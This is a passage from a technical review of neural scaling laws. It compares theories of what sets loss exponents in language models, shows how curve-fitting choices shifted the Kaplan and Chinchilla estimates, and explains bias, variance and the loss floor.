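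The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and automatically grouped its predictions into apparent skills. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law that matched the scaling exponent, a result they describe as tentative. Loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of just one, so predicting a typical token would have to draw on many skills.

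*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) separates how often a skill occurs from how much it contributes to the loss. If the frequency falls as k^(−ζ) and the contribution as k^(−β), the data exponent is (β − 1)/ζ. Setting both ζ and β to 1+a recovers a/(1+a).

In this account, a better learner could have the same exponent as a worse one. A network that needs half as many parameters per skill learns twice as many skills at any given size. With a = 0.34, its excess loss from limited size is 21% lower at every size, but its exponent is unchanged.

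### The statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a corpus, without fitting anything to the curve of loss against data. The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens h positions apart, it falls roughly as h^(−β). This β is unrelated to Zhao and Ren's. The second is how quickly the lowest achievable loss falls as the context gets longer. With h previous tokens, it approaches its limit as h^(−γ).

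A finite corpus gives only a noisy estimate of any correlation, with a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can make use of tokens h positions back only if their correlation stands out from this noise. Setting h^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives a maximum useful distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to exploit everything within that distance, most of its excess loss comes from what lies further back:

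$$L - E \;\propto\; \left(D^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both constants in TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | Correlation decay, β | Entropy decay, γ | Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

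On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35%.

They then trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on slices of different sizes. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates on both corpora. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data, and after rescaling by the measured constants, the curves for different context lengths largely collapsed onto one. The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was a partial exception. Its curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, although its overall loss still agreed with the predicted exponent.

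This is the most demanding test any data-based theory has passed, because the prediction had no constant that could be adjusted to fit the results. But nobody can measure the entropy at long contexts directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. They got consistent values from several architectures, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Another limit is that the useful distances in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current systems handle contexts of more than 100,000.

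The theory also assumes that the learner quickly masters what the available data allow it to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition and to have much worse exponents. They suggest that the text may determine the exponent for architectures that meet the condition, while the coefficients differ substantially.

### Fixed exponents from the architecture

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They place current language models in one universality class, a term from physics for a group of systems that share exponents despite differing in detail. The exponents for this class are 1/3 for training time, 1 for width and 1 for depth, and each has its own mechanism.

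The mechanism for training time lies in the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, a model has to push the scores far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this in a one-layer network. Let s be the spread of its scores. Once s is large, but still far below what the target requires, the excess loss is proportional to 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². With t for training time,

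$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s^3 \propto t \qquad \text{and} \qquad L-E \propto t^{-1/3}.$$

The slope shrinks as the model grows more confident, so learning slows. The only requirement on the text is that its next tokens be fairly predictable. Strictly, t is the number of training steps weighted by their size, but in a single pass through the data it is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which gives b = 1/3.

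A network's width, m, is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Two typical directions in an m-dimensional space have a squared overlap of about 1/m, so interference between features adds a loss proportional to 1/m. The argument for depth is that successive layers do similar work with partly independent errors, so averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ.

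A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width grows in proportion to depth, so N is proportional to m³ and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

Liu and Gore first fitted these formulas to three families of models with the exponents fixed, adjusting only the coefficients. They then let the exponents vary as a check.

| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Exponent when free to vary |
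|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The agreement is good for time and data. Liu and Gore call the Pythia evidence for width and depth less conclusive, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The Farseer runs can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, since the models always grow wider and deeper in the same proportion. Farseer's exponent for parameters is about three standard errors below 1/3, though Liu and Gore describe it as broadly consistent. They left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs, which they judged too little trained for the laws to apply. They present universality as a plausible hypothesis that needs more verification.

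The account of training time is also incomplete. In the larger Pythia models, the spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling with an exponent of 1/3. Liu and colleagues attribute the later drop in loss to changes in the direction of the parameters, which their derivation does not cover.

A larger problem is that any exponents shared by Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer might come from either the architecture or the text, since all three are transformers trained on large collections of text. Small experiments that varied the data give better evidence for the architecture. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent of 1/3 in their one-layer network when they gave its data power-law structure, and in a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

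### Text or softmax

Cagnetta's exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax has little effect, and the statistics of the data control the rate. Later the predictions sharpen and the softmax controls the rate. This is possible, but nobody has yet shown the same transformer moving from one regime to the other on corpora with different statistics.

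The theories also disagree about reusing text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, if a correlation is undetectable in a corpus of D tokens, training on the same corpus again doesn't help, because the noise comes from the limited sample. Liu and Gore think that the number of training steps limits pretraining, and that once a corpus is large and diverse enough, further passes through it may keep lowering the loss. Which theory is right affects how far the curves can continue as developers run short of new text.

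Both kinds of mechanism can operate in the same model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes a small network trained to reconstruct data made of many features with different frequencies. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss had the exponent that the skill-frequency argument predicts. With strong superposition, it represented all the features imperfectly, and the exponent for width stayed near 1 unless the frequencies were very uneven. Changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks parameters, switched the network between the two, so the same data gave different exponents depending on how the network learned. Four families of real language models showed signs of strong superposition, with a fitted exponent of 0.91.

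### When the learner changes the exponent

The skill-frequency argument assumes that every model learns the most common skills first. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, calculates what happens when a model doesn't. Suppose the k-th skill's contribution to the loss is proportional to k^(−1.6). A learner that acquires the skills in order has an exponent of 0.6. Another learner skips some, so that after it has learned N skills, the first one it has missed is around number N^0.25. Its exponent on the same data can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which later skills it has learned.

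Architecture can change the exponent. Wang cites work on predicting the forces between atoms, in which networks with built-in symmetry had different exponents for parameters, data and compute than networks without it. Zhao and Ren give a geometric reason. Five atoms have 15 coordinates, but six of those dimensions describe only the position and orientation of the whole molecule, which don't affect its chemistry. A network with the symmetry built in has to learn over only the other 9, so an exponent inversely proportional to the number of dimensions rises by two-thirds. Wang also cites artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, on which convolutional networks, whose design suits the hierarchy, improved faster than transformers. Lavie and colleagues add that an exponent can depend on whether a network learns its own internal features or leaves them almost unchanged.

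Other comparisons found shared exponents. Wang mentions a study of optimisers that got more stable forecasts by fixing the exponents and letting each optimiser rescale the resources. The most direct challenge to Liu and Gore is a transformer that runs its middle layers twice. They expect such looping to change only coefficients, but Wang reports that the looped model had a steeper curve of loss against compute than an unlooped one with closely matched compute requirements. The two models also differed in width and other design details, so the experiment doesn't show that looping was responsible. A lasting difference in slope would still count against universality, whichever design difference caused it.

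### A power law is no mark of intelligence

Much simpler systems, such as random-feature models and kernel regression, also follow power laws. A random-feature model is a network that keeps its internal weights at their random starting values and learns only how to add up the outputs. Kernel regression predicts from a new example's similarity to the training examples. Bahri and colleagues showed that random-feature models have the same two kinds of scaling as deep networks, one that depends on the data and one in which random variation dominates and the exponent is 1.

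The mathematics is nearly the same as for skills. These models decompose the data into patterns, and the i-th strongest pattern has strength proportional to i^(−(1+a)). The model learns the strong patterns first, and the total strength of the remaining patterns falls as a power law with exponent a. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reviews exact results for linear, kernel and random-feature regression, and traces the exponents other than 1 to power-law structure in the inputs and in the function the model must learn.

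A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore no evidence that a system reasons or understands, because linear regression can produce such a line too. The size of the exponent may still distinguish crude learners from good ones, since Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones. But the theories of Cagnetta and colleagues and of Liu and Gore both imply that the exponent varies little among language models that learn their own features from the same corpus.

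### Why coefficients may carry the differences

If two systems share an exponent, the one with the smaller coefficient has a lower excess loss at every scale. Suppose their excess losses are c₁C^(−g) and c₂C^(−g). They reach the same excess loss when

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} = \left(\frac{c_1}{c_2}\right)^{1/g}.$$

When g = 1/6, lowering the coefficient by 10% has the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute. The smaller the exponent, the more compute a given reduction in the coefficient saves.

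Liu and Gore's fitted coefficient for compute is 2,964 for Pythia and 1,486 for Farseer. Under the one-sixth law, that twofold difference corresponds to about 63 times the compute. Liu and Gore call the variation in coefficients across their three families modest, given the large uncertainties, and the comparison is rough because the families use different test text and tokenize it differently. They think Pythia's large, constant batch size may explain part of its disadvantage. If so, an ordinary training choice accounts for part of a large efficiency gap that comparing exponents would not reveal.

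In Liu and Gore's formulas, the coefficients also determine the best ratio of width to depth, about 64 for Chinchilla, and the best number of training tokens per parameter, 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer. Little is known about what determines the coefficients. Liu and Gore expect them to depend on the data, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and they want researchers to measure the effect of each.

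Ord's point that people become intelligent without reading the internet is consistent with either a smaller coefficient or a larger exponent. Suppose a learner needed only a thousandth as much text as a current transformer to reach the same loss. With a data exponent of 1/3, a coefficient one-tenth as large would be enough, since 1,000^(1/3) is 10, and the learner's curve would run parallel to the transformer's. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for a larger exponent in optimisers that improve on plain gradient descent, or in models that avoid spreading probability over the whole vocabulary at once. If the text sets the exponent, neither change would make the curve steeper.

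## How precisely exponents are known

Liu and Gore predict a data exponent of 1/3 for language models. The skill-frequency argument, given Chinchilla's exponent for model size, predicts 0.25. Choosing between the two requires knowing the real exponent to within a few hundredths. Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.28, but a later fit to the same training runs gave 0.37, and adding back five runs excluded from that fit gave 0.45.

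### How a fit produces an exponent

Researchers train a set of models, record the size N, data D and final loss L of each, and search by computer for the constants that bring a formula closest to the recorded losses. For the three-term formula, Hoffmann and colleagues minimised

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Huber}\left(\log \hat L(N_i,D_i) - \log L_i\right)$$

over E, A, B, a and b, where L̂ is the predicted loss and i runs over the models. The Huber function squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs have less pull on the curve.

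The choice of runs already limits what the search can find. Developers often train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, say 20. Then D = 20N, and if a and b are equal, the two power-law terms merge:

$$\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{(20N)^a} = \frac{A + 20^{-a}B}{N^a}.$$

Such runs determine the numerator but not A and B separately, so they can't be used to predict loss at 5 or 100 tokens per parameter. If a and b differ slightly, the terms no longer merge exactly, but noise can hide the difference. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits curves to runs with a single ratio and tests them on runs with other ratios. The average R², the share of the variance across runs that a curve accounts for, was 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

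In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) varied the fitting choices one at a time on three sets of training runs. The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters at large budgets was below 18 when they kept only runs with a ratio of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with a ratio of at least 22.

The learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, affects the losses. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (warmup) and lower it later. A schedule that suits large models can work badly for small ones, leaving them with higher losses than necessary. The curve then falls too steeply, and its exponent comes out too large.

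The search for the best-fitting constants can also stop before finding them. When Li and colleagues started a search from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, it ended almost exactly where it began, but starting from 4,500 different combinations of constants led to a better fit to the same data. Changing the objective, such as from Huber to squared errors, usually mattered less than the other choices, though it still gave a wide range of recommended model sizes.

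A popular alternative to the five-constant search is to fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes with it, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests this method on simulated losses without noise. A real loss curve isn't quite a parabola, so with a realistic spread of sizes, the method underestimated the best number of tokens at 10^24 operations by 2.9% for Chinchilla's formula. If researchers centre their sizes too high by the same factor at every budget, only the coefficient is wrong, but if that factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too.

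Readers often can't check how a paper's exponents were estimated. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described their curve-fitting method and 19 provided analysis code.

### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The allocation exponent is the power p in N ∝ C^p, where N is the best model size for compute C. In the three-term formula, p is b/(a+b). Kaplan et al. estimated p at 0.73, and Hoffmann et al. estimated it at about 0.50. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times as much data under the first estimate, but 32 times as large and trained on 32 times as much data under the second.

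Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to counting. A language model holds a table, the embedding, with a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter counts. From the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated the full count as

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

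where N excludes the embedding. The table adds 5% to a model of a billion parameters, doubles one of ten million, and makes one of ten thousand about a hundred times larger. In the smallest models, multiplying N by eight only doubles the total, so modest growth in total size looks like rapid growth by Kaplan's count.

Pearce and Song then simulated training runs from the refitted Chinchilla formula, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and excluding embeddings from the parameter count, as Kaplan did. The allocation exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. The counting method also explains part of the disagreement over loss. When fitted without a floor, the simulated losses fell with compute with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, near Kaplan's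 0.057, although the formula that generated them has an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for loss above the floor.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from the other end. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure with new models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected it step by step. For each step they fitted a power law and extrapolated it to Chinchilla's compute budget, with these results on one of their two datasets:

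| Procedure | Allocation exponent (95% interval) | R² | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.999 | 3 trillion |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.998 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.993 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.998 | 183 billion |
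| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.997 | 77 billion |

Kaplan's fixed warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. This was longer than the ideal training run for some small models, so they had to train on too much data to finish the warmup. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference between their exponent and Kaplan's to learning-rate decay, but correcting the decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

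Every row has an R² above 0.99, and the intervals barely overlap. The intervals measure how much the exponent would vary if the researchers repeated the same procedure, not any error the procedure makes every time. A reader with only the first row would see an excellent fit and a narrow interval, but the recommended model size would be about 40 times too large.

The two explanations partly overlap. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.88 directly from their runs and 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text per parameter update. Pearce and Song get close to 0.73 from Kaplan's counting method alone. Porian and colleagues get 0.72 by tuning the settings but keeping Kaplan's compute count and long warmup. Both papers conclude that the exponent is about 0.50 once the known errors are corrected.

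### The refit of Chinchilla

The constants in the three-term fit by Hoffmann and colleagues imply that a model with Chinchilla's budget should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. This conflicts with the other two methods in the same paper, which are in line with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the colour, to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because these had unusually high losses. As a check, they repeated the fit with those runs included. The figures after ± are standard errors, and the last row is calculated from the exponents.

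| | Published | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| Size exponent, a | 0.34 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Data exponent, b | 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| Data coefficient, B | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| Compute factor to halve excess loss | 90 | 49 | 35 |

The refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which removes the contradiction. Hoffmann and colleagues' code had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimized so small that the search stopped before it reached the best constants. Rounding added further error, because printing their data exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens.

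The early stopping also explains why the published confidence intervals were so narrow. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which they refit the curve to many random samples of their own runs, allowing repeats, and see how much the constants vary. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues found one about 0.05 wide and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs. In the original analysis, each refit stopped close to its starting point, so the constants hardly varied.

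*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the points again and obtained a central estimate of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide. The very narrow interval reappeared when each repeat started from the finished fit.

The allocation exponent, b/(a+b), is fairly stable. The refitted constants put it at 0.51 without the five runs and 0.57 with them. The data exponent is less certain. Liu and Gore's fit to these runs, which left out ten of them, gave 0.34. Fits to almost the same runs have therefore given 0.28, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.45. The published 0.28 came from a faulty search, and the other three are all well above the 0.25 from the skill-frequency argument. These three are compatible with 1/3, but they are equally compatible with a theory that predicts 0.40.

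### The floor and the exponent trade off

In the refit, the floor and the data exponent rose together. An artificial example shows why they tend to do so. Suppose the true loss is L = 1.7 + x^(−1/6), where x is compute in some unit, and a researcher fits a power law with no floor through the first and last of three measurements.

| x | True loss | Curve with no floor, exponent 0.042 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
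| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0% |
| 31.6 | 2.26 | 2.33 | +3% |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0% |
| 10^9 | 1.73 | 1.12 | −35% |

The true exponent is four times the fitted one, but the two curves differ by little more than 3% at most over a thousandfold range of compute. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the three measurements has an R² of 0.985, which many readers would take as confirmation.

Adding a floor to the formula helps only if the measurements are very accurate. If the middle loss is measured 1% too high, the curve through the three points has a floor of 1.52 and an exponent of 0.126. If it is measured 1% too low, the floor is 1.81 and the exponent is 0.209. Halving the excess loss takes about 250 times the compute in the first case and 28 times in the second. A lower floor means more excess loss, which has to fall proportionally more slowly to match the same data.

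Porian and colleagues saw this happen with real models. They fitted a curve to their best-tuned losses and got a floor of 2.01 and a compute exponent of 0.106. Adding two measurements from smaller budgets lowered the floor to 1.68 and the exponent to 0.092.

The form of the curve has the same effect on a larger scale. Chinchilla's formula assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated that interaction directly from a large grid of runs and found that it was not zero. They proposed

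$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k,$$

which becomes Chinchilla's formula when k = 1. On 134 runs of their own at Meta, k came out at 0.31 and the floor dropped from 1.75 to 1.14.

The inner exponents, a and b, roughly doubled, from 0.34 and 0.31 to 0.73 and 0.63, but they can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's because k multiplies them. With the best split of compute, excess loss falls as C^(−k·ab/(a+b)), so the exponent is 0.16 for Chinchilla's form and 0.10 for the new one. Although both forms describe the same runs, halving the excess loss takes about 70 times the compute under Chinchilla's form and roughly 700 times under the new one.

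On the Farseer runs, the new form put the floor at 0.03, close to zero. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is perfectly predictable, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, k was much closer to 1, and the two forms were about equally accurate.

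### Seeds, scatter and good practice

A 1% error in one measurement is realistic. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, used results from 485 published models in more than 40 families to estimate over 1,000 scaling laws. Retraining the same design from a different random start, or seed, changed the loss by up to about 4%. The 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues estimated is only about 1% of a loss of 2, and some carefully tuned sets of runs lie within 1% of a fitted curve on average. But most experimenters train only one model per size, which makes a 3% bend hard to tell from an unlucky seed.

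Choshen and colleagues found that when scaling laws were used to predict the loss of the largest model in a family, the best error they typically achieved was about 4%. Predictions with larger errors can still be useful, because many training decisions change the loss by more than that. All five constants often differed greatly between families, yet a curve that used another family's size constants sometimes predicted well. Different sets of constants can give nearly the same losses, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the exponents are correct.

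They advise that a large model is usually more informative than a small one, but several small models can be better than one large model because their random errors partly cancel. They also recommend using losses recorded during training, which improve the fit as long as researchers discard roughly the first tenth of each run. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and including a loss floor in the fit. Li and colleagues provide a checklist of what to report, including the starting values of the search and the range of model sizes.

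### Curves that bend

All these fits assume that the exponent stays the same at every scale. A broken power law allows it to change from g₁ to g₂ around some scale x₀:

$$L - E = \frac{c}{x^{g_1}}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-f(g_2-g_1)}$$

Here c is a coefficient and f sets how gradual the change is. The exponent is g₁ far below x₀, where the bracket is close to 1, and g₂ far above x₀.

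Suppose the exponent falls from 1/6 to 1/12 around x₀ = 10^6, with f = 1. The excess loss is then less than 0.01% higher than it would be without the break at x = 1,000, but 78% higher at x = 10^9. No realistic experiment that ended at x = 1,000 could detect the break, whatever its R². A break after which progress speeds up would be just as hard to detect. People who expect progress to stall and people who expect it to accelerate can therefore both draw a curve that matches every run so far.

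Some bends in scaling curves have ordinary causes, such as the floor in total loss. In Pearce and Song's analysis, Kaplan's allocation exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models and 0.51 for very large ones, changing around ten million parameters, where the embedding makes up half the model. This bend disappears when all the parameters are counted. A bend in a published curve might therefore come from how the parameters were counted, and researchers have to rule that out before interpreting it as a change in how models learn.

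### Errors inside and outside the fitted range

Videau and colleagues tested both formulas on runs they had kept out of the fit. Within the range of the fitted runs, Chinchilla's form had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 0.8%. On three larger models, with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, its error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new form. When they repeated the test five times with different subsets of the runs, the 5.2% error varied by only about 0.3 points, so close agreement between refits did not mean that the forecast was accurate.

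Prediction error grows as a scaling law is extrapolated further. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, using size constants from another model family. The error was 15% when the largest model in the fit had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. Yet with the same method, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter ones to within 1%. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely be extrapolated, and only 13 of the 51 papers in their survey trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

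### Which claims need more precision

Planning a training run leaves considerable room for error. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as mainly about dividing compute between model size and data, and the loss is not very sensitive to that division. Under the refitted formula, a model with Chinchilla's budget that trains on 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20 has a loss only 0.004 nats higher. The mistake wastes about 15% of the compute, which is expensive but does not ruin the model.

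Arguments about intelligence usually depend on constants that the data determine less precisely. For example, the claim that models have learned nearly everything text can teach them depends on excess loss, the distance between a model's loss and the floor. The published formula and the refit put Chinchilla's total loss at 1.94 and 1.97, a difference of less than 2%, but its excess loss at 0.25 and 0.16, a difference of more than a third. If important abilities appear only close to the floor, as nost feared, a forecaster needs to know how far away the floor is.

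Forecasts of when models will reach some target loss have the same weakness. Cutting excess loss to a tenth takes 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute with the refit of Chinchilla and 6.5 with the published constants. For the Meta runs, it takes about 6 orders of magnitude with Chinchilla's form and between 9 and 10 with the new form. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Ord cites, this reduction would take from about 9 to about 16 years. These estimates exclude the uncertainty about which loss, if any, corresponds to general intelligence.

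A difference between two exponents must be larger than the differences that fitting choices produce to support a claim that one kind of learner improves faster than another. An exponent of 0.15 in one paper and 0.18 in another is not evidence of a better architecture, since two fits to Chinchilla's runs differ by nearly that much. A comparison is more convincing if the same team trains both learners over the same range and fits the results the same way, because some of the errors then affect both curves in similar ways.

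The claim that returns diminish doesn't depend on knowing the exponents this precisely. Every compute exponent in these fits, with or without a floor, is below 0.2, so halving the quantity it describes takes more than 30 times the compute.

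## Variance in a model's errors

A scaling law predicts a model's average error but not how consistent its errors are. One model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, while another with the same average error is right on some attempts and wrong on others. Trying again helps only the inconsistent model, which can make it much more useful than the other.

### Noise, bias and variance

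Suppose a model has to predict a measurement y, which equals a true value f plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The model's prediction g varies from one attempt to the next around an average ḡ. On any one attempt the error is

$$y-g = (y-f) + (f-\bar g) + (\bar g-g).$$

Square this and average over many measurements and attempts. The noise and the model's deviations from its own average are independent, and both average to zero, so the cross terms vanish. With angle brackets for averages, this leaves

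$$\langle (y-g)^2\rangle = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar g)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\langle (g-\bar g)^2\rangle}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For example, suppose the true value is 10, the noise variance is 1, and the model predicts 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average prediction is 13, so its bias is 3. The expected squared error is 14, the sum of the noise variance (1), the squared bias (9) and the variance of the predictions (4). Averaging many of the model's predictions would remove the 4 and correcting its overestimate would remove the 9, but no change to the model can remove the 1.

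The attempts can be separate training runs, as in most textbooks, or repeated answers from one trained model.

Loss has a similar decomposition. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q those that one trained model assigns. Let q̄ be the average of q over many training runs (a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one). Then

$$\langle L\rangle = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q) + \langle \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q)\rangle,$$

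where H(p) is the entropy of the text and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the noise term, which the floor in a scaling law is meant to estimate. Excess loss is therefore bias plus variance across training runs, and a curve fitted to the total loss can't separate them.

The variance across one model's repeated answers does not appear in this formula, because the loss depends on the model's probabilities and not on the tokens it samples. An ideal predictor of fair coin tosses gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and has the lowest possible loss. Yet if it answers by sampling from those probabilities, two of its answers will disagree half the time.

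### Why the floor is not a ceiling on ability

In the numerical example, a model that predicted the true value exactly would still have an error of 1, because the measurements scatter around that value. This error limits how well anyone can predict the next measurement, but not how much anyone can know about the quantity being measured.

A novelist may call a character Anna or Maria, and no reader, however intelligent, can tell which before seeing the name. Choices like this raise the lowest loss a model can reach, but they aren't evidence of how well a predictor can reason. A model whose loss has almost stopped falling may have learned nearly everything that can be predicted in the text, but that doesn't mean it has reached the limit of human or possible intelligence.

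Reaching the floor could take more ability than the people who wrote the text had. Suppose a page lists the number 62,615,533 followed by its prime factors in order, 7,907 and 7,919. The number fully determines the factors, so they add nothing to the floor. The page's author could have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, factoring their product would be far beyond any human author.

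Such passages are rare, so a model can also get very close to the floor without this kind of ability. If one token in a million requires it, and the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the missing ability adds about 0.00001 nats to the average loss. No published fit estimates the floor nearly that precisely.

An ideal predictor of text would not necessarily give good answers. If a third of the people who write about some question get it wrong, the ideal predictor assigns a third of the probability to wrong answers. Developers therefore train models further to give correct answers instead of typical ones. This can make a model more accurate than the people who wrote its training text, but worse at predicting ordinary text.

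### Error that shrinks as one over the data

In one kind of scaling, variance alone sets the exponent. The average of D independent measurements, each with variance σ², has an expected squared error of σ²/D, so doubling the data halves this error, whether the measurements are of people's heights or the temperature of a lake.

Bahri and colleagues argue that neural networks behave in the same way when one resource is small and fixed while the other grows. Take a small network and train it on more and more data. For any fixed setting of its parameters, the average loss on D random examples differs from the loss on all possible examples by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. Training minimises the loss on the sample, so it finds parameters θ that miss the best ones, θ\*, by a random amount of typical size D^(−1/2). For one parameter and a smooth loss,

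$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + L'(\theta^*)(\theta-\theta^*) + \tfrac12 L''(\theta^*)(\theta-\theta^*)^2.$$

The slope L′(θ\*) is zero because θ\* is the minimum. The average of (θ − θ\*)² is proportional to 1/D, so the average loss approaches its limit as 1/D.

Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime because the error comes from the variance across samples of training data. A similar argument applies to a very wide network trained on a small fixed dataset, where the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit shrinks in proportion to one over the width. Neither derivation uses any fact about the task except that the loss is smooth. Bahri and colleagues have not proved the result for every training procedure.

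Networks of about 1,000 parameters, trained on much larger datasets to test the theory, had exponents close to 1 across different datasets, network designs and loss functions. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) studied the same regime on three standard image collections and found exponents of about 0.5 for both data and width. They could not reproduce the exponent of 1 and suspect that different learning rates and starting values are responsible. The exponent may therefore be less universal in practice than in theory.

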